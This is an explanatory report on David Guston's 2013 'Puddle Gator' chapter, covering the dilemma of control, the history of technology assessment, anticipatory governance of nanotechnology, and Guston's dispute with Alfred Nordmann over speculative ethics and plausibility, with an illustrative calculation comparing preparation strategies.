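# David Guston's "Puddle Gator" Chapter (2013) on Creativity, Anticipation and Responsible Innovation

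## Where the chapter came from: governing technology before its effects are known

"Daddy, Can I Have a Puddle Gator?": Creativity, Anticipation, and Responsible Innovation is a ten-page chapter by the American political scientist David H. Guston in *Responsible Innovation*, a 2013 book from Wiley. Its title and section headings indicate that it is about how a society can prepare for new technologies when nobody can predict what they will do. Guston had by then worked on this question for more than a decade, and the book became a standard reference for a new field. The chapter is also part of a long dispute with the philosopher Alfred Nordmann, who doubts that responsible innovation needs pictures of the future at all.

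According to Guston's curriculum vitae, he spent the summer of 1987 as an intern at the Office of Technology Assessment, which then advised the US Congress on new technologies. He earned a doctorate in political science at MIT in 1993, taught public policy at Rutgers University for a decade, and moved to Arizona State University in 2005. He directed its Center for Nanotechnology in Society from October 2005 to September 2016. Nanotechnology is the study and design of materials at the scale of atoms. The center's staff studied how people make decisions about it and tried to improve those decisions while the technology was still new.

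### The dilemma of control

The standard formulation of the problem that all this work addresses is the "dilemma of control", from Collingridge's *The social control of technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can still change it easily, but they know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. Once the effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

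The motor car, for example, was still a small trade in 1900, when the United States had some 8,000 registered vehicles. A government could have imposed almost any terms on it, but would have had little to base them on. By 1910 registrations had reached almost 500,000. ACOLA's *Locked into the car* (2018), a case study from Australia's council of learned academies, lists congestion, accidents, sedentary habits and land use among the consequences, along with the freedom drivers gained. It also describes how mass adoption produced lock-in through roads, car parks and repair facilities. People who live and work in places laid out for driving cannot give up the car without rebuilding much else.

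Collingridge advised people to prefer technologies they can correct later, rather than calling for better forecasts. He recommended keeping several options open, choosing designs that still work when someone has made a mistake, and favoring many small units over a few very large ones that depend on specialized and expensive infrastructure. Genus and Stirling complain that writers on responsible innovation cite the dilemma constantly but engage little with this advice. Some of those writers hold that reflection by researchers and early public involvement can overcome the dilemma. Urueña (2022), in *Responsibility through Anticipation?*, says that treating the dilemma as something to overcome is a common mistake. This seems right, because earlier involvement does not supply the missing knowledge about a technology's effects and at best helps people make better use of the years when the technology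 is still easy to change.

### From expert reports to the laboratory

Organized attempts to anticipate the effects of technology are older than Collingridge's book. Technology assessment, the study of a technology's effects on society for the benefit of decision makers, began in the United States in the mid-1960s. Congress passed the Technology Assessment Act in 1972, and the Office of Technology Assessment operated from 1974 to 1995. Under its charter, the office was to provide "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology. Experts estimated likely costs and benefits and gave legislators findings meant to be objective and free of value judgments. This made the side effects of technology a regular part of a legislature's work for the first time.

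The office's position was as much a weakness as its methods. Guston and Sarewitz (2002), in *Real-time technology assessment*, described the arrangement as "science proposes, society disposes". A study usually needed a political trigger, so assessors tended to start after a technology had become an issue, and they worked at a distance from the laboratories where researchers were making the choices. According to *Reinventing Technology Assessment*, in Issues in Science and Technology, the office also never developed a way to gather the informed views of ordinary people. Congress abolished the office in 1995.

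Dutch researchers had meanwhile moved assessment from parliament into the design process. Constructive technology assessment, which they developed from the mid-1980s, feeds its results back to the people building the technology, so that social effects become design criteria alongside cost and performance. Its practitioners map the interested parties and the technical options, run small controlled trials to reveal surprises, and arrange talks between innovators and the public. Urueña points out that they used scenarios to make designers reflect, whereas earlier experts had tried to estimate likely impacts, and that they treated people's expectations as one of the forces driving technical change.

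Guston and his colleague Daniel Sarewitz wanted to start earlier still, in the research itself. At that stage there is often no product to try out, so Guston and Sarewitz replaced the Dutch trials with opinion polls, focus groups and scenarios. Their real-time technology assessment has four parts, which run at the same time and inform one another:

- case studies of earlier technologies that resemble the new one;
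- maps of who is researching what, and where;
- surveys and media analysis that track what people know, hope and fear;
- joint assessment of possible effects by researchers and lay people.

One of Guston and Sarewitz's examples is artificial zeolites, crystals with tiny pores that chemists can design to a chosen size and shape. Released into dirty air, the crystals might trap organic pollutants, but they might also end up in people's lungs. Surveys at the research stage, while the crystals were still an idea, would reveal that worry and identify possible "showstoppers". Researchers and lay people would then discuss an initial scenario, labeled S, and work out variants of it, S′ and S″. The researchers might return to the laboratory with different questions. The assessors would record the discussions and count a shift from S to S′ or S″ as an outcome of the process.

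Guston and Sarewitz called it a testable hypothesis that deliberation of this kind leads researchers to make choices that enhance good effects and reduce bad ones. The test is weaker than it sounds because research changes direction for many reasons. Without comparable laboratories that held no such discussions, a departure from S does not show that the discussions caused it. They were more open about another difficulty, which is that public concern tends to arise after a technology reaches the market, and long after in the case of the internal combustion engine. Few people may care to spend time on a technology that has no products. Their remedy was to begin with projects that raise issues similar to those in existing controversies.

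In their 2002 paper, Guston and Sarewitz described the spread of technology through society as "largely unpredictable, and thus not subject to anticipatory governance". Yet within a few years Guston was directing a center devoted to anticipatory governance. He still considered technology unpredictable, but the term's meaning had changed from control based on foreknowledge to an approach that doesn't require it.

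### Anticipatory governance in Arizona

Congress created the opportunity with the 21st Century Nanotechnology R&D Act of 2003, which required federal nanotechnology programs to bring societal concerns into research and to seek regular public input. Guston (2010) recounts in *The Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* that the National Science Foundation first planned a single center with about $13 million, then divided the award. Arizona State received $6.2 million for 2005 to 2010 and the University of California, Santa Barbara, $5 million. With half the money it had asked for, the Arizona team dropped two of its four planned research themes, including environmental health and safety. A renewal brought another $6.5 million. The National Nanotechnology Initiative, the federal program for the field, puts total funding for both centers from 2005 to 2015 at over $23 million.

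In *Anticipatory Governance of Nanotechnology* (Barben, Fisher and colleagues, 2008), Guston and his three coauthors built the center's approach on three capacities: foresight, engagement and integration. The usual definition of anticipatory governance appears in Guston's *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014): "a broad-based capacity extended through society" that can draw on many kinds of input to manage emerging technologies "while such management is still possible". In terms of Collingridge's dilemma, that means before the technologies become entrenched.

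The framework expanded real-time assessment from a research program into an ability that a whole society might have. It also considered a wider range of decisions. Guston observes that arguments about new technologies often shrink to a choice between "doing" and "banning", and he lists options between the two: licenses, liability rules, patents, treaties, technical standards, codes of conduct, public education and protest, as well as decisions inside the laboratory. Anticipation here means being ready for several futures rather than predicting one.

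Foresight means exploring several plausible futures. For one workshop, the center worked with a laboratory designing a table-top device to scan small samples of blood, urine or saliva for signs of disease before symptoms appear. The participants developed scenarios of how such a device might enter medicine and society. Guston reports that the researchers changed the focus of their work as a result.

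Engagement is a two-way exchange between researchers and the public. The center's largest such effort was the National Citizens' Technology Forum of March 2008, on the use of nanotechnology and related fields to enhance human abilities. *National Citizens' Technology Forum* (Hamlett, Cobb and Guston, 2008) describes how seventy-four people at six sites across the United States read a 61-page briefing, met in person for two weekends, and questioned experts during nine two-hour online sessions. Each received $500. The share who were at least somewhat certain that the benefits of enhancement would exceed the risks fell from 82 percent before the forum to 66 percent afterwards. Support for publicly funded research also fell but stayed strong. All six groups doubted that regulation would be effective, and five wanted research on treating disease to come before research on enhancement.

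The forum is good evidence that lay people can learn about a technology that barely exists and form distinct views on it. It is weaker evidence of what Americans in general would conclude, because the participants had volunteered and were somewhat more liberal and educated than the population. The forum also had no direct way to influence policy. Guston conceded that the center had run it as a demonstration, and asked who would now run a national forum to influence decisions.

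In integration, social scientists and humanists work alongside scientists and engineers. Under the Socio-Technical Integration Research project, ten doctoral students carried out twenty laboratory studies in North America, Western Europe and East Asia. The students discussed the researchers' decisions with them as the work went on, hoping to affect it, whereas ethnographers ordinarily try not to disturb the laboratories they observe. According to Guston, the scientists typically became more aware of the social side of their choices, and some laboratory practices changed. These effects on researchers were reported by the organization that ran the project. A few years of laboratory visits could hardly establish whether those effects led to better technologies.

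Barben and colleagues hold that none of the three capacities can develop alone, and the center's work supports this to some extent. Citizens need scenarios to discuss, scenario writers need scientists to correct them, and a social scientist in a laboratory needs some knowledge of what the public values. Combining the capacities, which Barben and colleagues call "ensemble-ization", is expensive, and by 2010 the federal program that paid for it was due to end. Guston took some encouragement from the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, which let American universities profit from patents and changed academic habits within a generation. But Bayh-Dole offered universities money, and Guston acknowledged that anticipatory governance still had to find its own incentives.

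### Responsible innovation and the 2013 book

Responsible innovation is the idea that researchers, funders and publics should steer new technology towards socially desirable ends while people are still developing it. The term was not yet widely used in 2002, when Guston proposed that universities set up "centers for responsible innovation" to counterbalance their growing commercial interests. In *Responsible research and innovation*, Stilgoe and Guston attribute its later success in Europe partly to policymakers' wish to avoid expensive surprises. Europeans had rejected genetically modified crops, and the Netherlands had abandoned a rollout of smart energy meters after privacy objections that officials recognized too late.

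The new approach took over much of anticipatory governance and aimed it at a wider group. As Stilgoe and Guston explain, the earlier experiments had often relied on academic scientists and engineers who were willing to take part. The next step was to reach the institutions that pay for research and set its direction. Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten (2013), in *Developing a framework for responsible innovation*, gave it four dimensions:

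- anticipation, or systematic thinking about what is known, likely, plausible and possible;
- reflexivity, in which researchers and institutions examine their own commitments and assumptions, and the limits of what they know;
- inclusion, which brings new voices into decisions about science and asks who has power over how an issue is framed;
- responsiveness, the capacity to change course when public values or circumstances change.

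Foresight and engagement reappear here as anticipation and inclusion. Responsiveness matters most for the dilemma of control, since the other three achieve little if nobody can change the project afterwards. Genus and Stirling see in responsiveness a trace of Collingridge's preference for correctable technologies. They also find little in the literature about power, or about who must answer for the direction of innovation.

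*A Framework for Responsible Innovation*, by Owen, Stilgoe and colleagues including Guston, appeared in the same book as Guston's chapter. It presents a parallel version of the framework, using the adjectives anticipatory, reflective, deliberative and responsive, and has been cited more than 600 times. Richard Owen, John Bessant and Maggy Heintz edited the 312-page volume, *Responsible Innovation: Managing the Responsible Emergence of Science and Innovation in Society*. The digital edition came out in late April 2013, with print to follow in May, according to *Managing the Responsible Emergence of Science and Innovation in Society* (2013), a notice from Fondazione Bassetti, an Italian foundation where Guston had given a seminar three years earlier.

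Its thirteen chapters cover business strategy, public dialogue, regulation, finance, information technology and geoengineering (deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate). Guston's chapter is the sixth, on pages 109 to 118. It addresses the first of the four dimensions, and a section headed "Understanding Anticipation" follows its brief introduction.

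## The argument of 2013: preparing without predicting

Guston's chapter has an introduction, three sections titled "Understanding Anticipation", "The Politics of Novelty" and "The Challenge of Speculative Ethics", and a conclusion, none much longer than two pages. This account reconstructs his argument from the book's contents list, passages that other scholars have quoted or summarized, and his other writings.

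A puddle gator is presumably an alligator small enough to live in a puddle. Guston writes on the chapter's first page, in a phrase that Lauren Withycombe Keeler and Rider Foley quote, that synthetic biology "sees biology in distinctly engineering terms". Synthetic biology is the design and construction of organisms, or parts of them, on engineering principles. The title and the phrase suggest, though they don't confirm, that the child is asking for a pet that somebody would first have to design. The wish was not absurd, because genetically altered aquarium fish were already on sale, but nobody could have predicted a miniature alligator from data on past pet sales.

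Guston also complains, on the second page of the introduction, that "there is less conceptual development around anticipation, and even poorer intuitions", probably compared with the other elements of responsible innovation. Judging by his other writings, he was most troubled by the intuition that anticipating something means predicting it.

### Anticipation as a capacity

In *Anticipatory Governance*, the slides for a talk in Tempe, Arizona, Guston (2011) traced "anticipate" to the Latin *ante-* and *capere*, meaning to take into possession beforehand. He linked it to "capable" and "capacity", and said it is not a synonym for "expect", "predict" or "foresee".

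A prediction turns out to be true or false, but a capacity is something people have more or less of, and it can be worth having even if the event they had in mind never happens. A town that trains its fire brigade for a blaze at the chemical works has made no mistake if the works never burn, and the training will be of some use in other fires.

People can also predict well and still be unready. In *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*, Nordmann recalls an exercise in which physics students ran across a basketball court and tried to drop a ball so that it would bounce on a marked spot. They knew the law of inertia, by which a released ball keeps moving forward, but many still let go right above the spot and missed it. Basketball players get the timing right with hardly a thought for the law. Nordmann uses the story as evidence that anticipation does not simply improve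 as knowledge of the future grows. Although he criticizes Guston on most of this, the story supports Guston's argument equally well.

The capacity Guston had in mind belongs to a society, and much of it consists of working relations between people. In his slides, he traces the idea to the biophysicist Detlev Bronk, who wanted social scientists to work alongside natural scientists so that many problems "may not arise in the first instance". In *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'*, Guston adds that the work should lead scientists, engineers, policy makers and others to reflect on their roles in new technologies.

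The chapter apparently treated anticipation as a way to influence events. According to a reviewer of the book, Guston compared it with writing war scenarios, in which planners aim to shape events on the battlefield and not merely await them. Anticipation differs from prediction in this respect too, since a warning that leads people to prevent a disaster has succeeded even though the forecast disaster never happens. But the comparison overstates how much control innovation policy has, because an army has a chain of command, while the power to steer a technology is spread among companies, funders, regulators, courts and buyers.

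Thinking of anticipation as a capacity makes success harder to measure. Anyone can score a forecast once its date has passed, but it is much less clear what would show that a society had become better at anticipating. Besides the changes in laboratory work, Guston lists a different way of talking to museum visitors among the Arizona center's outcomes. An outsider could verify such changes, but they do not show that people will cope better with the future.

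### Where creativity comes in

Creativity is the first of the three subjects in the chapter's subtitle, and according to the reviewer's summary, the creativity inherent in innovation is the basic reason prediction fails. People can extend a trend in past prices to estimate what manufactured DNA will cost in ten years if its price keeps falling at the present rate. But they cannot use that trend to predict what products somebody will think of making with the DNA, because describing a future invention in full detail would amount to inventing it.

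Nordmann makes much the same distinction. Rising sea levels are an extrapolation from the world as it is, and people can act on them without special insight into the future. A world transformed by a new technology depends on breakthroughs, and on changes in people, that present trends do not contain, so Nordmann concludes that nobody can anticipate it. Guston seems to have concluded that people must use their imagination where they cannot extrapolate from trends. On this reading, creativity has two roles in his argument. It makes forecasts fail, and it supplies the material for preparing without them.

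Withycombe Keeler and Foley, who build on the chapter, give a good example of the imagination required. At the end of Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*, the monster leaves across the Arctic ice. Readers pity its loneliness, and the book has helped inspire generations of ethicists to ask about the moral standing of artificial beings. Hardly anyone asks how a new species would affect the polar bears. Thinking of that question takes some inventiveness, but ecologists can then study it with ordinary methods. For synthetic biology, Withycombe Keeler and Foley want researchers to ask which applications are plausible, how these would affect the social and natural systems they enter, and how they would interact with other changes happening at the same time.

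Some evidence suggests that looking ahead and inventing help each other. In psychological experiments, people who worked out the implications of their ideas then solved problems in more original ways. But these experiments tested individuals on set tasks, so they provide little evidence about whether a national program of scenario workshops would make anyone more inventive.

According to the reviewer, Guston insists that claims about consequences rest on empirical data and theory, and he rejects empty speculation, although his section on speculative ethics also defends thinking about technologies that do not yet exist. The usual test for an imagined future is plausibility, or whether it could reasonably happen, which is a weaker standard than likelihood. In the 2011 slides, Guston collected doubts about this test, including "Plausible to whom?" and the worry that plausible futures may merely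 be those that suit conventional wisdom. Preparing for the unexpected requires strange ideas, but a panel of sensible people asked to judge plausibility will tend to reject them, as many such panels would have rejected the puddle gator.

### An example with four futures

A small example, invented for this report, uses a calculation to make the case for preparing without predicting easier to judge. Suppose a regional government expects synthetic biology to matter within ten years and can afford one program. Its advisers describe four futures, only one of which will happen, and estimate the probability of each.

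| Future | Chance | Does a factory plan help? | Does a general capacity help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered microbes make chemicals in sealed factories | 40% | Yes | Yes |
| Farmers spread engineered microbes on their fields | 25% | No | Yes |
| Shops sell engineered animals as pets | 20% | No | Yes |
| The industry moves abroad and local laboratories close | 15% | No | No |

The factory plan trains inspectors to check tanks, pipes and waste water. It helps in the most likely future, which accounts for 40 percent of cases. The general capacity consists of a laboratory that can identify engineered organisms, officials with the authority to stop a release, and a standing panel of scientists and residents. It helps with factories, fields and pets, which together account for 40 + 25 + 20 = 85 percent of cases.

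This comparison counts how often each program helps, but not how much. Suppose the factory plan does an amount of good *v* when factories come, and the general capacity does an amount *g* in each future where it helps. If the two programs cost the same, the general capacity does more good on average when 0.85*g* is greater than 0.40*v*, that is, when *g* is more than about 47 percent of *v*. The general capacity can therefore be the better choice even if it does only half as much good as the factory plan when factories come. If *g* is below that 47 percent threshold, the government should train the inspectors.

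The general capacity also helps in the factory future, so it is useful at least as often as the factory plan, whatever the percentages are. The advisers need the percentages only to weigh the capacity's breadth against the plan's depth. This is the best interpretation of preparing without predicting, and it is a fairly strong one, because such percentages are mostly guesswork early in a technology's life.

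But the advisers chose the four futures, and they may have missed one. Suppose there is a fifth, with a true chance of 30 percent, in which neither program helps. If the other chances shrink in proportion, the factory plan helps in 28 percent of cases and the general capacity in 59.5 percent. The general capacity still comes out ahead, but the government is far less safe than it believes, and its advisers will go on reporting 85 percent. More calculation with the same four futures cannot expose the error, so someone with different experience has to point out the missing one.

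Guston's answer was to involve more people in imagining the future. *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* ends with a hope of amplifying "the still, small voices of folks previously excluded" from offering visions of the future. Withycombe Keeler and Foley give a reason to think the usual group is too narrow. They name scientists, corporations, marketers and issue advocates as the most prominent sources of ideas about where new technologies are going. In a preliminary review of writing on the future of synthetic biology, they found a good deal about patients and doctors but little about ecosystems.

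Consulting more people adds scenarios to the list but doesn't complete it, and any list can do harm if officials mistake it for the full range of possibilities. Aykut et al. warn that experts who produce knowledge about the future also make it less open, and may narrow people's sense of what politics could bring about. In the example, a government with four well-researched scenarios might be slower to notice a fifth possibility than a government with none.

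### The politics of novelty

Which futures people imagine depends partly on whether they think something is new. The chapter's third section is about the politics of novelty, or how and why different people present a technology as new or not new.

Researchers who want a grant have reason to stress how new their work is. From the early 1990s, scientists used the prefix "nano" in more and more of their article titles and grant proposals. Some were almost certainly relabeling existing work to suit the latest trend in funding, although real technical advances also contributed to the increase. Makers of new products often have the opposite incentive when dealing with regulators, who tend to ask for more evidence about an unfamiliar product. The maker therefore gains by stressing the product's resemblance to something already on the market.

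A company that engineers yeast to produce a food flavoring, for instance, might tell investors and patent examiners that nobody has ever made such an organism, then tell the food regulator that brewers have worked with yeast for thousands of years. Both statements can be true, since the genes may be new and the hazards familiar. Opponents can likewise attack the yeast as unprecedented meddling with life or as one more way for large companies to take business from small farmers. Asking whether a technology is new is therefore of little use without specifying in what respect.

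Claims about novelty affect anticipation from the start. Officials who accept that a product is familiar will apply existing rules and past data without convening a scenario workshop. If they accept instead that it is revolutionary, they may hold the workshop but also believe the promoters' promises. Anyone who wants to prepare sensibly has to ask who is claiming that the product is new and what they stand to gain. Guston knew this difficulty first-hand, since in *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* he answers a criticism that nanotechnology is too indistinct to govern at all.

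Sujatha Raman, who studies the relationship between science and democracy, thinks scholars have paid too little attention to this part of the chapter. Usually, scientists and engineers determine what is novel, and social scientists then ask whether it is safe, ethical and acceptable to the public. Raman wants researchers to investigate the novelty itself. For example, synthetic biology might be new as science but not as a business model, or new in its physical risks but not in its effects on society. Raman also argues that novelty is not valuable in itself and has to be assessed against the problem the technology is supposed to solve.

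Promoters of a technology seldom face the question of whether it is novel enough to serve the public good. An ingenious product that fits into existing markets may leave poverty and inequality unchanged. Raman's example is resistance to antimicrobial drugs. Synthetic biology might make new drugs cheaper to produce, but that would not necessarily make it a good solution for poorer countries. Raman wants researchers to also look for economic models and institutions under which the technology could be developed differently, and to include social changes, such as measures against poverty, on the same agenda.

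The proposal improves on an ordinary scenario exercise by adding the question "what else?" to "what if?" All four futures in the example above involve synthetic biology, and none includes another way for the region to get its chemicals or harvests. The proposal also has weaknesses. People disagree about the public good, so somebody must still decide what counts as novel enough. And modest technologies can do much good inside unreformed institutions, as when a cheaper drug helps patients through existing clinics without changing the social order.

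### Can anticipation and prediction be kept apart?

Guston's argument depends on a distinction between anticipation and prediction that people do not make in ordinary language. Nerlich (2014), in *Anticipation and prediction*, looked up the histories of the two words after a colleague insisted that they were different. Some of what she found supports Guston. One of the earliest senses of "anticipation" in the Oxford English Dictionary is taking possession of something beforehand, including using money before it is available, and a text of 1548 uses the word for a payment of that kind. Some market traders also make a distinction very like Guston's. For them, prediction is a belief that something will happen, and anticipation is being ready, with a plan, for what might.

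Other dictionary entries support Guston's argument less well. "Foresight" is one of the three capacities in his framework, and the dictionary first defines it as the action or faculty of foreseeing what must happen. "Prediction" often has nothing to do with the future, as when someone infers an object's size from its weight. Climate scientists use "projection" for a conditional statement of what to expect if, for example, greenhouse gases increase, and such a statement can become a forecast. Nerlich concludes that these concepts overlap and are hard to separate.

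*Forecasting and Responsible Innovation* (Moniz, 2022), a review of a Spanish book whose title begins with *anticipación*, translates the word as "forecasting" throughout. An English reader could easily conclude from this blurring of the two terms that responsible innovation recommends forecasting, which Guston wanted it to give up.

Nerlich's evidence shows that word choice alone cannot separate preparing from predicting. Guston explains the Latin origin of "anticipate", but that won't persuade an official who has used it all her life to mean "expect". The distinction has to rest on what people are trying to do. Someone who forecasts that farmers will adopt an engineered microbe has failed if they don't, while someone who prepares for the possibility has failed only if they do and nobody knows how to respond.

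The preparation still requires some prediction. The regional laboratory in the example can prepare without knowing whether farmers will ever spread the microbe, but it needs a reliable estimate of how long the microbe would survive in the soil if they did.

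## The dispute with Alfred Nordmann over imagined futures, 2007 to 2022

Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, criticized what he called speculative ethics, in which writers rely on unchecked claims to treat an imagined technology as though it were already on its way, then debate its consequences. He did not target Guston, but one of his examples was a research project at Guston's university on transhumanism, the movement to overcome human limits by technology. Guston responded in the 2013 chapter, and in 2014 Nordmann criticized anticipatory governance itself.

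### From "if" to "then"

Nordmann objects to reasoning that starts from a possibility and ends in a demand. For example, someone might argue that if engineers could connect brains directly to machines, the machines might read people's minds, so lawmakers must protect mental privacy now. The speaker admits at first that the technology may never exist, but ignores that uncertainty when making the demand.

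Nordmann's sharpest example concerns aging. He grants that if doctors could stop it, people would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounts to murder. But he says this turns too easily into the claim that anyone who doubts the research today is complicit in murder. He does not attribute this claim to anyone in particular, but he quotes the longevity campaigner Aubrey de Grey, who sees no difference between preventing a death through medicine and preventing it by defeating aging.

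Sometimes the leap looks like a calculation. Nordmann cites the draft minutes of a workshop on devices that let paralyzed people spell out words by concentrating. According to the minutes, the devices produced 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits, or five letters, four years later, and at a similar rate of progress they might match natural speech by 2020. But two figures are too few to show how the rate will grow. Speech at 150 words a minute is roughly 7,000 bits a minute. If the rate had kept growing twentyfold every four years, the devices would have reached that in about 2013. If it had grown by the same 38 bits every four years, they would have produced about four words a minute in 2020. Implants that turn attempted speech into text did arrive in the 2020s, but nobody could have predicted the date from those two figures.

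Nordmann has no such complaint about warnings of climate change, because scientists and politicians first asked whether the warming trend was real.

Nordmann fears that imagined futures distract ethicists, who have limited time. While they debate machines that read thoughts, surgeons already implant electrodes that relieve tremors and severe depression and can alter a patient's mood as soon as they are switched on. He accepts wild scenarios as thought experiments, provided nobody mistakes them for foresight. He also recommends "vision assessment", which asks how credible a promised technology is, what problem it would solve, and what its appeal reveals about the present.

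All this depends on correctly judging which futures are incredible, and Nordmann's record is mixed. He ridiculed the philosopher Nick Bostrom for asking readers to consider that intelligent machines might exist within fifty years, and he counted legal responsibility for machines among the distractions. AI systems now prove long-open theorems and complete work on their own that would take a skilled person days, so the possibility Bostrom raised deserved attention.

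### The defense of speculation

The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied in 2008 that the issue of speculation was a distraction. If ethicists avoided speculative scenarios, she argued, science would advance without ethical guidance, and some of the most important work in ethics would stop. She thought they should work on whatever protects or produces the most value. By that standard, an unlikely disaster can deserve attention if it is bad enough. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a million deaths means a thousand deaths on average, ten times as many as an accident certain to kill a hundred.

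In *(Im)Plausibility2*, Nordmann rejects this kind of multiplication as a way to decide what to take seriously. Some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Nordmann considers the idea implausible and unworthy of sustained discussion, however terrible the outcome would be. Yet somebody had to examine the physics before anyone could safely dismiss it. Roache's approach has the opposite weakness, because nobody has data on the chance of an unprecedented event, and if the imagined disaster is large enough, almost any guess will rank it above a known problem.

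Other writers have tried to settle the matter by asking what speculation is for. Hansson, in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?*, accepts extreme examples in basic moral philosophy if the principles under discussion are supposed to hold in extreme circumstances. He finds them harder to justify in applied ethics, and harmful when they draw attention from urgent issues. Armin Grunwald, a German scholar of technology assessment, similarly allows speculation about future technology as "explorative philosophy" but denies that it can be applied ethics. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines*, by contrast, defends speculation about computing because it lets people raise questions that would otherwise go unasked. Johnson and Romanis (2023), in *The relationship between speculation and translation in Bioethics*, warn that a uniform demand for practical impact could wrongly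 restrict speculative work.

The division between philosophy and practical advice is sensible, but Guston could not defend scenarios as pure philosophy because he wanted them to influence what scientists do in the laboratory.

Guston defended speculative thinking on political grounds. According to Nordmann, he appealed to freedom in opposing a ban on it. On page 115 of the chapter, Guston warned that an "ethical ostrich that hides from the future to focus on the present" may well help to perpetuate present injustices. Presumably he meant that companies and funders plan their futures whatever ethicists do, so an ethicist who waits for a finished product will find that other people have already decided whom it will serve.

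That is a fair warning to anyone who ignores research agendas, but Nordmann had not proposed ignoring them, since vision assessment examines the promises behind current research. Looking ahead can also perpetuate injustice, because an ethics committee that spends a year discussing designer babies has less time for people who cannot get to a clinic.

### Nordmann's answer in 2014

In *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*, Nordmann accepts that it is always good to be prepared, but he denies that preparation requires even tentative knowledge of what the future might hold. His first evidence is the physics students who missed the mark on the basketball court. He then turns to people who prepare well, such as firefighters who rehearse for an airplane crashing into a nuclear power plant and learner drivers who are taught that a child may follow a ball into the street. Both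 groups know such things can happen because versions of them have happened before. Nordmann says they deal with a "trivial" future, which is just the known world at a later date.

Preparing for that future takes experience, adaptable institutions and a habit of taking nothing for granted. It also helps to know history. Someone assessing the promise of targeted drug delivery, for instance, can look at what became of earlier promises about rational drug design. In 2007 Nordmann had criticized James Wilsdon, then at the think tank Demos, for moving human enhancement from science fiction to the marketplace within half a sentence. But in *From foresight to hindsight*, a reply to the 2014 essay, Wilsdon endorsed Nordmann's emphasis on history and asked what skills and organizational changes the art of anticipation would require.

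Nordmann also argues that looking too hard at the future can blind people to the present, and he gives fracking as an example. He says assessors assumed that the latest science would determine the future energy mix, so an old idea took them by surprise. He offers no evidence of what the assessors were studying. Even if he is right, their mistake was to equate the future with new inventions, and a scenario exercise that included old techniques under new prices might have corrected it.

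Nordmann thinks it is incoherent to try to anticipate the "non-trivial" future, a world transformed by breakthroughs. People who have lived with mind-reading machines for decades will not value privacy as people do now, and nobody today can adopt their point of view. He considers it paternalistic to judge their technology by present values. He also argues that trying to anticipate such a future encourages an illusion of control, because history is a haphazard product of intentions, accidents and politics. He makes the same charge against assessors who treat the Collingridge dilemma as a problem to solve by finding the right moment to intervene.

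Nordmann suggests imagining alternative worlds without presenting them as possible futures. Readers of a utopia are like tourists who see another way of living, weigh it up and perhaps bring something home. This approach could be applied to a scenario from a Dutch research project, in which 4TU, a federation of technical universities, describes a future where laboratory and computer models have replaced animal testing in the development of drugs for brain diseases. People would ask whether they want such a world and what they should do about it now, without asking whether it is coming.

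In a note citing the ostrich remark, Nordmann denies that his view confines thought to the present. He thinks the anticipators are confined, because they treat certain technologies as already half-formed and can only adjust to them. In another note he asks whether people who try to anticipate the future exercise their freedom, as Guston believes, or confirm that they are "beholden to technology".

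Nordmann's argument depends on the difference between the two kinds of future, but he doesn't distinguish them clearly. He lists human cloning among the surprises that can happen in the known world. Nobody had cloned a human, but scientists had cloned sheep, which is presumably why he includes it. By that standard, engineered microbes on farmland also belong to the known world, and so does the puddle gator, since shops were already selling genetically altered fish. The kind of anticipation Nordmann accepts therefore covers much of what a government would want to prepare for in synthetic biology.

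The charge of paternalism is too broad. People who fund research towards an imagined world they find attractive also shape their successors' lives according to present values, whether or not they call that world a future, and so does anyone who builds a dam. Alternative worlds help people decide what to want, but they are less useful for guarding against threats. Officials need to know which unwelcome developments could actually occur so that they don't train inspectors for impossible ones.

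### What counts as plausible

That makes plausibility hard to avoid, and Nordmann himself has given one of the clearest accounts of it. He describes possibility as a series of steps. A mountain of gold the size of Manhattan breaks no law of nature, but nobody could build one, so it is physically possible and technically impossible. Something feasible must be technically possible and also fit the money, law and infrastructure of a given world. A plausible development is feasible and easy enough to imagine that it would not terribly surprise people. Horse-drawn public buses are feasible, as the past proves, but no longer plausible. It makes sense to ask about probability only for plausible developments.

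Futures that depend on breakthroughs require two judgments of plausibility, which Nordmann calls "plausibility squared". If machines could read minds, the police might well arrest people before they commit a crime, but a world with such machines may itself be implausible. Huge mirrors in space to cool the planet are the reverse case, an implausible project in a quite plausible world of climate catastrophe. Nordmann knows of no agreed way to combine the two judgments. Probabilities can be multiplied, which at least shows how fast confidence should fall as assumptions are added. If a scenario rests on three assumptions, each with a 70 percent chance given the ones before it, the chance that all three hold is only about 34 percent.

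Nordmann proposes restating such claims in one of two ways. People can drop the word "future" and discuss the mind-reading world as an invention, judging only whether it is desirable, or they can turn the claim into one about current research that requires no leap of faith. He expects many claims to fail when restated the second way and suspects that all of them should.

Guston's center took a different approach in its NanoFutures project, which Selin (2014) describes in *Negotiating Plausibility*. The staff developed plausible visions of nanotechnology, asked members of the public which alternatives they preferred, and used the answers to refine the visions. This is a reasonable way to start discussing a technology with unknown outcomes, but preferences are a better guide to which futures to work for than to which ones could happen. An exercise that mixes the two questions may produce scenarios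 that are popular but unlikely.

Scenario builders treat plausibility as a necessary condition, but according to *Understanding "plausibility"* (2019), there is still no agreement on what it means or how to test for it. Urueña says they can use the concept to exclude futures that fall below some standard, but should also use disagreements about plausibility to find out what each participant takes for granted and whose ideas the group dismisses too quickly. This partly answers the worry that panels of sensible people will reject every strange idea, though it doesn't establish when a panel should stop considering one.

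### Four uses of an imagined future

Nordmann's critics mostly replied that he had misunderstood what scenarios are for. Urueña summarizes three replies. Simone van der Burg held that people use scenarios to reflect on the meaning of their decisions rather than decide blindly. Marianne Boenink, writing in 2013, before the essay on anticipation appeared, said that scenarios, if carefully written, can show how easily things might turn out otherwise. She also thought they train practical wisdom, the ability to judge a particular situation well. Cynthia Selin, one of Guston's coauthors in 2008, complained that Nordmann lacked a background in futures studies, where scholars have long examined the different uses of scenarios.

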